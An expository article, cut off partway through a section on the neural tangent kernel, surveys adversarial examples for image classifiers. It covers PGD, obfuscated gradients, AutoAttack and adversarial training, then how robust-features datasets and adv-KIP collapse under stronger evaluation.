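# Synthetic training data for adversarial robustness, and how it holds up against strong attacks

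## Adversarial examples, attacks and training data

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. Researchers have looked for defences for over a decade. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this work as a persistent cycle in which one group proposes a defence and another breaks it with an attack designed for that defence.

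The defence that has lasted best is adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network during training. It is partly effective but takes a lot of computation. Since 2019 several groups have tried to put the robustness into the training data instead. They synthesise a dataset once, hoping that anyone can then train a robust network on it in the ordinary way, without attacks. Whether the network proves robust depends a good deal on how strong the attacks against it are, so this section explains the attacks first.

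### Budgets and accuracies

To a computer a picture is a list of numbers, here between 0 and 1. Write $x$ for that list, $y$ for the correct label and $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier returns. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, and $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and $p$ determines how that change is measured. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

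Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both for a public leaderboard of defences. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in near-pure black and white, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 is common because a person can still read the digit after a change that large.

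Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly when there is no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Papers in this field mostly assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and all the weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and look at the output. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that norm budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker doesn't have to stay within them. They argue for using them anyway because a model that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

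How can a change of 8/255 per pixel value matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model, and a small calculation in their spirit makes the point. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight, adds up the products and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight have size 0.01, some with a plus sign and some with a minus. A certain photograph of a cat scores 0.5. The attacker lowers each pixel value that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and raises each one that has a negative weight by the same amount. A single change moves the score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all 3,072 changes push the same way, and together they come to

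$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

The score drops from 0.5 to about −0.46, and the answer changes to "dog". In general, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs with weights of average magnitude $m$, so it grows with the number of pixels even though the budget per pixel is fixed.

Random noise of the same size does almost no harm. If the attacker picked the direction of each change by coin toss, the changes would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.017. The choice of norm also matters. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 moves this score by at most 0.28, which is too little to flip it.

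The linear explanation is exact for linear models but much less reliable for deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing* argued that networks are linear enough for it to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by measuring where a network behaves linearly, and reported that real images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Only the idea that many tiny, coordinated changes add up carries over safely to deep networks.

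### Projected gradient descent

An attacker can compute which way to change a given image to fool a deep network, even though this direction can't be read directly from the weights. Training uses a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is high when the network with weights $\theta$ gives the wrong answer on $x$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel value, which shows whether to increase or decrease that value to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step in that direction, changing each pixel value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ to produce $x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, this raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9%.

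Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\right).$$

The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and applies the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$, which clips any value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. After a fixed number of rounds (twenty for PGD-20), the attacker stops and checks the label. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection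 shrinks the perturbation back to the permitted length if it is too long.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. This assumes that the network's gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples.

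### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a network is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, and Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected. Researchers therefore estimate it by running an attack and counting the images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example. Because the image counts as robust whenever the attack fails, the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and adding another attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Certification methods prove lower bounds,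 but these are often far below the true value.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because one working attack disproves a claim of robustness, but no number of failed attacks can prove it.

An attack can search badly because its gradient is useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect, which they named obfuscated gradients. They described three kinds. Shattered gradients arise when a defence contains an operation that is numerically unstable or has no usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. Stochastic gradients arise when a defence randomises the network or its input, which makes the gradient from one random draw a poor guide to the next. Vanishing and exploding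 gradients arise when a defence chains so many network evaluations together that the derivative becomes extremely small or extremely large.

In each case the adversarial examples still exist, but the attacker lacks a useful gradient for finding them. Athalye and colleagues found a workaround for each kind of defence. They replaced the operation that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, averaged the gradient over many random draws, or rewrote the problem in variables whose gradients neither vanish nor explode. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Its original evaluation on CIFAR-10 reported 50% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 without any adversarial training, but the new attack reduced this to 0%.

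Strictly, Athalye and colleagues kept the term for defences whose construction necessarily breaks the gradient, and used the older "gradient masking" for the wider phenomenon, which includes networks that learn to have misleading gradients. Later authors are looser, and apply "obfuscated gradients" to networks of an entirely ordinary design as well. The same paper lists five warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
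- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- an attack with an unlimited budget fails to reach 100% success;
- random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Any of these five signs is good reason to suspect gradient obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the habit of treating them as a sufficient test, since gradient obfuscation can occur without them. The 2018 paper had already warned that the signs might not cover every case.

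### Strong tests: adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of it and restricted only by the budget and other stated limits. By 2020 nearly every paper on a new defence included what it called an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with well-known tools. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without considering what the new one required. The paper concludes that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen and that a person has to tune the attack to each defence, which is inconvenient for anyone who wants a standard test.

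AutoAttack is the best available substitute when nobody has done that work. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of four attacks with fixed settings, which removes the risk that the person testing a defence tunes them badly.

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points; if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. It maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, for 100 steps.
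2. Targeted APGD uses the same search with a different loss and aims at specific wrong classes, nine of them in turn.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary into a given wrong class and then checks whether it fits the budget. It comes from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) and still uses gradients, though of the class scores instead of the loss.
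4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It proposes random changes, looks only at the scores that the network returns and keeps whatever helps, for up to 5,000 queries.

The loss in the second attack deserves a closer look. Let $z_i$ be the network's raw score for class $i$, let $z_{\pi_1}\ge z_{\pi_2}\ge\dots$ be the same scores in descending order, and let $t$ be the target class. The attack maximises

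$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2}.$$

The numerator pushes the target's score above that of the correct class. The denominator cancels the scale of the scores, so multiplying every score by a thousand leaves the ratio unchanged. Cross-entropy does depend on this scale, and its gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for three networks, as percentages of CIFAR-10 test images. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is either 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal. The first is Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The second comes from a 2020 paper by Pang and colleagues on replacing the usual training loss. The third comes from a 2020 paper by Xiao and colleagues, who proposed an activation function meant to deprive attackers of gradients.

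| | Mądry and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14 | 93.52 | 79.28 |
| APGD-CE | 44.75 | 89.48 | 39.99 |
| Targeted APGD | 44.28 | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75 | 0.00 | 79.28 |
| Square | 53.10 | 35.82 | 20.44 |
| All four together | 44.04 | 0.00 | 18.50 |
| Figure in the original paper | 47.04 | 31.4 | 52.4 |

Pang and colleagues' network appears to have 89% robust accuracy when tested with APGD-CE alone, but the right figure is zero. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB had no effect. The gradient-free Square Attack did best, which is the second warning sign on the list. Croce and colleagues later gave Square thirty random restarts on that network instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack had therefore exposed the problem but still overstated the network's robustness. It now prints a warning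 whenever Square brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient attacks reach.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one of 49 networks without random components, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for thirteen of them. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimal test for new defences, which is about right. It adjusts its step sizes as it runs but is not tailored to the defence, so it is not an adaptive attack in the sense above, even though some papers call it one. A collapse under AutoAttack shows that a defence is not robust at that perturbation budget, but a defence that withstands it may still fail against other attacks.

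It remains a popular benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it with 1,024 validation images per model. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that attacked images at 8/255 are so easy to detect that a simple filter would stop nearly all of them in practice. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark's realism, but it does not excuse a defence that fails at 8/255 after being claimed robust there. Detectors also have a poor record against attackers who take them into account. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* cites early work in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten of them.

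### Adversarial training and its price

Ordinary or standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice one takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the network as it currently stands, updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and goes on to the next batch. The network changes with every update, so the attacker has to produce new examples all the way through.

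In their 2018 survey of nine defenses, Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in two, one of which was adversarial training. They measured 47% accuracy under attack for it on CIFAR-10, and the 44.04% in the table above, from a much stronger test, is only three points lower. An upper bound that falls only slightly when attacks improve is the best evidence of robustness one can reasonably expect without a proof.

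The extra computation in adversarial training comes mainly from the inner loop. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as a normal weight update, so training against a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks also need to be considerably larger than ordinary ones of similar accuracy, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this widens the gap further. Changing the architecture means repeating this training, and changing the threat often does too, because training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives only limited protection under other norms. Robust networks are also less accurate on clean inputs, and this loss was noticeable in every highly robust CIFAR-10 model that Croce and colleagues had collected. In 2026, *Laundering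 AI Authority* still lists poor scaling, poor transfer between threats and the loss of clean accuracy as the method's weaknesses.

### Optimising the training set instead of the weights

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, stated the alternative in its most direct form. Let $f(\cdot\,;D)$ be the classifier that results from standard training on a dataset $D$. Then choose the dataset:

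$$\min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta\,;D),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker is the same as before, but the formula no longer contains the weights. Its unknowns are now the pixels of the training images and possibly their labels.

Robust datasets are attractive largely for practical reasons. The attacks are computed once, by whoever makes the dataset, and everyone else can train with ordinary software and the usual amount of compute. A dataset is also easier to share than a model, since it works with any codebase and does not tie the user to one architecture. Tsilivis and colleagues add that the objective directly targets the quantity of interest, the loss under attack at the end of training, and that robust datasets might speed up research on trustworthy models generally. These benefits depend on the robustness transferring to networks that were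 not used to make the data. They had some reason to expect this, because an image that fools one network often fools others with different architectures, but whether robustness transfers in the same way has to be tested.

The problem is harder than the formula suggests, because $f(\cdot\,;D)$ is the result of an entire training run. Deciding whether to lighten or darken one pixel of one training image requires knowing how the change would alter the trained network, and how the altered network would then perform under attack. Kernel regression simplifies this by replacing the training run with a closed-form formula, and other methods use approximations.

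Much of the machinery comes from dataset distillation, the synthesis of a small training set that stands in for a large one, a line of work that Tsilivis and colleagues trace to a 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues. Distillation is a two-level optimisation. Let $T$ be the real data and $S$ the synthetic set, and write $L(\theta;S)$ for the average loss of the weights $\theta$ on $S$. The task is

$$\min_{S}\; L\big(\theta^{*}(S);\,T\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{*}(S)=\arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\,S).$$

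The lower level trains a network on the synthetic images, and the upper level adjusts those images until the trained network does well on the real ones. Researchers give the size of the synthetic set $S$ in images per class (IPC). CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while a distilled version at IPC 10 has ten per class, or 100 in total. The standard objective does not include adversarial attacks. Optimising for robustness requires perturbing the images of the real set $T$ inside the upper level, which brings back the maximisation from adversarial training. The synthetic set need not be small when the aim is robustness, and Tsilivis and colleagues used some CIFAR-10 sets with as many as 40,000 images, four fifths of the original training set.

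## The robust features dataset of 2019

The best-known dataset of this kind appeared three years before Tsilivis and colleagues wrote down that objective. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built it for *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* to test an explanation of why adversarial examples exist, not to provide a defence. They proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the label. Networks learn these patterns because they are useful, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change. Many other researchers saw adversarial examples as flaws of the trained network, caused by overfitting or the large number of pixels. If Ilyas and colleagues were right, removing the faint patterns from the training images should make standard training produce a robust network. Tsilivis and colleagues later named the dataset the robust features dataset, or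 RFD.

### Robust and non-robust features

The paper gives its definitions for two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. "How furry is this picture?" would be a feature if someone could write it down. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho ,$$

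which means that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the agreement survives the worst change that the attacker may make to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma ,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$.

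Suppose that $y\cdot f(x)$ averages 0.8 for one feature and that an attacker can lower it by 0.2. The feature still points to the right class at 0.6, so it is robust. Another feature averages 0.3, but the attacker can lower it by 0.9. This feature helps the classifier when there is no attack, but under attack it averages −0.6 and points to the wrong class.

In this model, a classifier returns the sign of a weighted sum of features. Standard training favors any feature that correlates with the label, whether robust or fragile. Adversarial training favors robust features because it computes the loss with each feature at its worst value within the perturbation budget.

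### How the dataset is made

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used an adversarially trained network as a filter, on the assumption that the features it relies on are mostly robust. They took these features to be the activations of its penultimate layer, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the class scores. Call this set $F_C$. The ideal new dataset $\widehat{D}_R$ would satisfy

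$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{D}_R}\big[f(x)\cdot y\big]=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)\cdot y\big] & \text{if } f\in F_C,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Only the features that the robust network uses remain useful for predicting the label. The procedure for CIFAR-10 approximates this.

1. Train a ResNet-50, a common deep architecture, adversarially with seven-step PGD at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Let $g(x)$ be its penultimate activations on image $x$.
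2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, draw another training image $x_0$ at random, whatever its label.
3. Starting from $x_0$, change the pixels by gradient descent to minimise $\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$. This takes 1,000 steps of length 0.1, with pixel values clipped to the range from 0 to 1 but no perturbation budget.
4. Store the resulting image $x_r$ with the label $y$ of the target image $x$.

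The starting point matters because the third step controls only the features in $F_C$. If the descent started from $x$ itself, the distance would already be zero, and the descent would return $x$ with its fragile patterns intact. Starting from a different image of the same class would be nearly as bad, since that image has fragile patterns typical of the class. A random starting image also has fragile patterns, but they come from its own class and are uncorrelated with the stored labels across the dataset, so a network gains nothing by learning them. This works only if the descent leaves features outside $F_C$ roughly unchanged, which the paper states as an assumption.

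Ilyas and colleagues also tried starting from random noise, with 10,000 steps instead of 1,000.

The optimisation of the images uses no attack, so all the robustness has to come from the source network. Making the dataset therefore still requires adversarial training, followed by 1,000 gradient steps on each of 50,000 images. Those steps alone take compute comparable to a thousand passes of standard training over CIFAR-10.

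### The original result

Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on the dataset in the standard way and tested them on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives accuracies in percent. Robust accuracy is accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks. They built the control dataset by the same procedure, with a standard network as the source.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
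| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Standard, RFD started from images | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Standard, RFD started from noise | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Standard, control started from images | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The control shows that matching activations does not produce robustness by itself, and that the source network has to be robust. Ilyas and colleagues also report the same results for new networks whose architecture differs from the source network's, which counts against the idea that the images merely encode the source network's weights.

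The evaluation was careful by the standards of 2019. It included PGD with increasing numbers of steps, up to 2,500, a search over step sizes, and 1,000 steps with a loss by Carlini and Wagner that compares raw class scores. Robust accuracy levelled off at 48.27% under both attacks. The plateau shows that the attacks had converged, but both follow gradients, so the result can't rule out obfuscated gradients.

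Even in these figures, the RFD network is well short of the adversarially trained one. To help explain the gap, the paper reports the RFD network's robust accuracy at budget 0.25 on three sets of images: 77.33% on the RFD training images, 62.49% on new images made from the test set by the same procedure, and 48.27% on the ordinary test set. So part of the drop comes from imperfect generalisation, and part from the difference between synthetic images and real photographs.

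Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is "not necessarily tied to the standard training framework" and is also a property of the dataset. They added in a footnote that it may have other causes.

### The collapse under AutoAttack

Networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on their own optimised datasets resisted PGD but failed under AutoAttack, so they returned to the RFD to find out whether the fault lay in their method or in robust datasets more generally. They built a new RFD from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and also used the public version from Ilyas and colleagues, which comes from an $\ell_2$-trained network. They trained a simple CNN with three convolutional layers on each dataset, as well as AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet20. The table gives mean accuracies in percent over three runs. The $\ell_2$ budget is 128/255, or about 0.5.

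| Network | New RFD: clean | PGD-20, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Public RFD: clean | PGD-20, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 59.15 | 52.91 | 0.00 | 65.25 | 63.73 | 0.47 |
| AlexNet | 51.62 | 25.64 | 0.02 | 57.07 | 26.58 | 0.62 |
| VGG11 | 61.59 | 34.64 | 0.40 | 68.41 | 47.49 | 6.94 |
| ResNet20 | 66.29 | 7.35 | 0.00 | 72.36 | 35.71 | 0.19 |

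All four architectures kept less than 0.5% accuracy when trained on the new dataset. With adversarial training on the original photographs, the same architectures kept between 18.95% and 35.35% under the same test, so the architectures do not explain the low accuracy on the new dataset.

Networks trained on the public dataset did equally badly under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, where the best one kept 1.19% accuracy. That test is harsh, though, because changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the budget used to train the source network. The $\ell_2$ column in the table is a fairer comparison, but three of the four networks still fall below 1% there.

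Some of the PGD figures look suspicious even without AutoAttack. On the public dataset, the simple CNN lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy to an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the 2019 paper lost about twenty points at the same budget. A small network trained without adversarial examples is unlikely to lose so much less than one trained with them, and Tsilivis and colleagues found that its gradients vanish around correctly classified images. Their procedure may have made this worse, because they chose the learning rate and when to stop training by robust accuracy under PGD, which can favour networks with vanishing gradients over robust ones.

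*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) later rebuilt the experiment and found a large gap without using a gradient-free attack. Under targeted PGD with 100 steps at 8/255, the adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy and the network trained on the robust dataset kept 2.0%.

### A milder result from a second test

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also ran AutoAttack on networks trained with robust datasets, but found accuracy above zero. They built their own versions of the RFD and trained a ResNet-18 on them for 50 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack at the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 was 18.93% with an $\ell_2$-trained source network and 14.14% with an $\ell_\infty$-trained one. For the dataset from the $\ell_2$-trained source, they also measured accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, half the usual size, and got 14.35%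 under PGD with 1,000 steps and 12.37% under AutoAttack.

These figures are far below the 70.90% of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in 2019. But 18.93% is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported at the same budget, and the two-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack is far smaller than the fall from 52.91% to zero.

Li and colleagues point to data augmentation, the random flipping and shifting of training images, as the reason the two tests differ so much. Tsilivis and colleagues trained without it, whereas the settings that Ilyas and colleagues list for the CIFAR-10 RFD include it. When Li and colleagues added flips and crops to training on their $\ell_2$ dataset, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at $\ell_2$ 0.5 rose from 8.24% to 19.49%. Clean accuracy rose much less, from 77.82% to 81.79%.

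Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, since 8.24% is still well above what three of the four networks kept in the earlier test. Tsilivis and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser and trained most of their CIFAR-10 networks for 2,000 epochs, forty times as long. Neither paper isolates the effect of these choices. Neither team attacked the 2019 network itself, so its 21.85% is still an upper bound, which AutoAttack might lower by a few points or almost to zero.

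Li and colleagues then asked whether the robustness would carry over to networks that learn without labels. They used three methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and ran AutoAttack at $\ell_\infty$ 4/255. For the dataset made with an $\ell_\infty$-trained supervised network, the worst of the three methods had 0.23% accuracy under attack. Supervised training on the same images did little better, at 3.52%.

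They conclude that the dataset gives "a false sense of robustness" and that robust data may need to be combined with changes to the training method. The phrase fits the label-free results well but is rather strong for the supervised networks trained on the $\ell_2$ dataset. Their robustness was low, but most of it held up under the better attack.

### What remains of the feature account

The AutoAttack results show that the RFD is not a dependable source of robustness. A model trained on it may have almost no robust accuracy at $\ell_2$ 0.5 or about 19%, depending on training details that would normally seem harmless, and evaluating with PGD may not reveal which.

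They also weaken an argument that the original team made in August 2019, when the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper along with replies. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) presented the RFD as a counterexample to any claim that some standard component, such as the ResNet architecture or stochastic gradient descent, leads to vulnerability whatever the dataset. The team wrote that networks with all these components "generalize robustly" to CIFAR-10 when trained on the RFD. That claim is now too strong, but a weaker version is still justified if the figures of Li and colleagues are correct, because standard training on the original photographs gives 0% accuracy at $\ell_2$ 0.5 and any real gain over that must come from the data.

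The dataset's failure is much weaker evidence about whether non-robust features exist, because the construction only approximates the ideal distribution. The source network misclassified 29% of test images under attack at budget 0.5, so some of its features were not robust, and nobody could check that every feature outside the penultimate layer had become useless. A network trained on the new images may have learned fragile patterns that the construction failed to remove.

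Another experiment in the 2019 paper gives better evidence for the feature account, and its result does not depend on the strength of any attack used for testing. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training image, perturbed the image within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 until a standard network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it as that class. To a person, the whole dataset looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it reached 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set when the wrong classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when every label was shifted to the next class in the list. Guessing would give 10%. With shifted labels, the visible content of each training image is always paired with the wrong class, so the network can only have learned the right one from the perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also reproduced this finding.

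*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a comment in *Distill*, qualifies this result by showing that perturbations can also add faint robust features. In the random-label dataset, these accounted for at least 23.5% accuracy, out of a total that he put at 88%. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point and replied that they had designed the shifted-label dataset to exclude this explanation, because its robust features favour the wrong class.

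In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) raised a more serious objection. He built adversarial examples that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still classify them correctly. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, they fooled their target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples transferred 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with his examples, accuracy on the true labels was 2.5%, so these perturbations contained nothing useful to learn.

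Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data have no fragile patterns. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and a simple linear classifier can withstand $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.9. He flipped 10% of the labels and trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted almost all of them, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on nearly every test image. He considers the 2019 definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every data distribution has features that satisfy it.

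Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They argued that fixing flaws in networks will not remove the problem as long as useful non-robust features exist. Nakkiran's result is compatible with that, and he agrees that standard PGD finds features. But his result means that a dataset stripped of every non-robust feature could still produce a vulnerable network.

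Li and colleagues dispute how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on images that contained only these features, using supervised learning and the three label-free methods, and divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images. The ratio was 0.307 in the worst case, compared with 0.791 for robust features. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one training method. This changes little for the robustness of an ordinary classifier, because supervised training will still pick up the shortcuts and an attacker can still reverse them.

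## adv-KIP: optimising a dataset through kernel regression

The robust features dataset requires an adversarially trained source network. Tsilivis and colleagues wanted to avoid that requirement by directly optimising the training images so that standard training on them gives a low loss under attack. They presented their method, adversarial Kernel Inducing Points (adv-KIP), as a poster at a 2022 ICML workshop, and warned in the abstract that the robustness it produced was "somewhat fallacious".

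adv-KIP replaces the neural network in the objective with kernel regression, a classifier whose trained form fits in one line of algebra. The method then relies on the result carrying over to real networks.

### Kernel regression

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that takes two images and returns a number for how similar they are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new image $x$ from its similarity to each of the $n$ training images:

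$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i)\,\alpha_i .$$

With ten classes, a label is a list of ten numbers, usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Each weight $\alpha_i$ is also a list of ten numbers, and the classifier picks the class with the largest output.

Training means finding weights that reproduce the training labels. Write $X_S$ for the training images, $Y_S$ for their labels and $K_{SS}$ for the $n\times n$ table of similarities between them. The weights have to satisfy $K_{SS}\,\alpha=Y_S$, so $\alpha=K_{SS}^{-1}Y_S$ and

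$$\hat f(x)=K(x,X_S)\,K_{SS}^{-1}\,Y_S .$$

Kernel regression involves no repeated weight updates, random starting point or decision about when to stop. Kernel ridge regression, a common variant, adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $K_{SS}$ before inverting it. This makes the calculation more stable, but the resulting model no longer fits the training labels exactly.

If $k$ is differentiable, so is the whole formula. We can therefore compute how the prediction changes with each pixel of a training image, which we need in order to optimise a dataset. We can also compute the derivative with respect to the test image $x$, which PGD requires.

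### The neural tangent kernel

Any similarity function would give a classifier, but images optimised for an arbitrary one would have no particular reason to help a neural network. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, identified the kernel that governs how a network learns. For a network $f$ with a single output and weights $\theta$, it is

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

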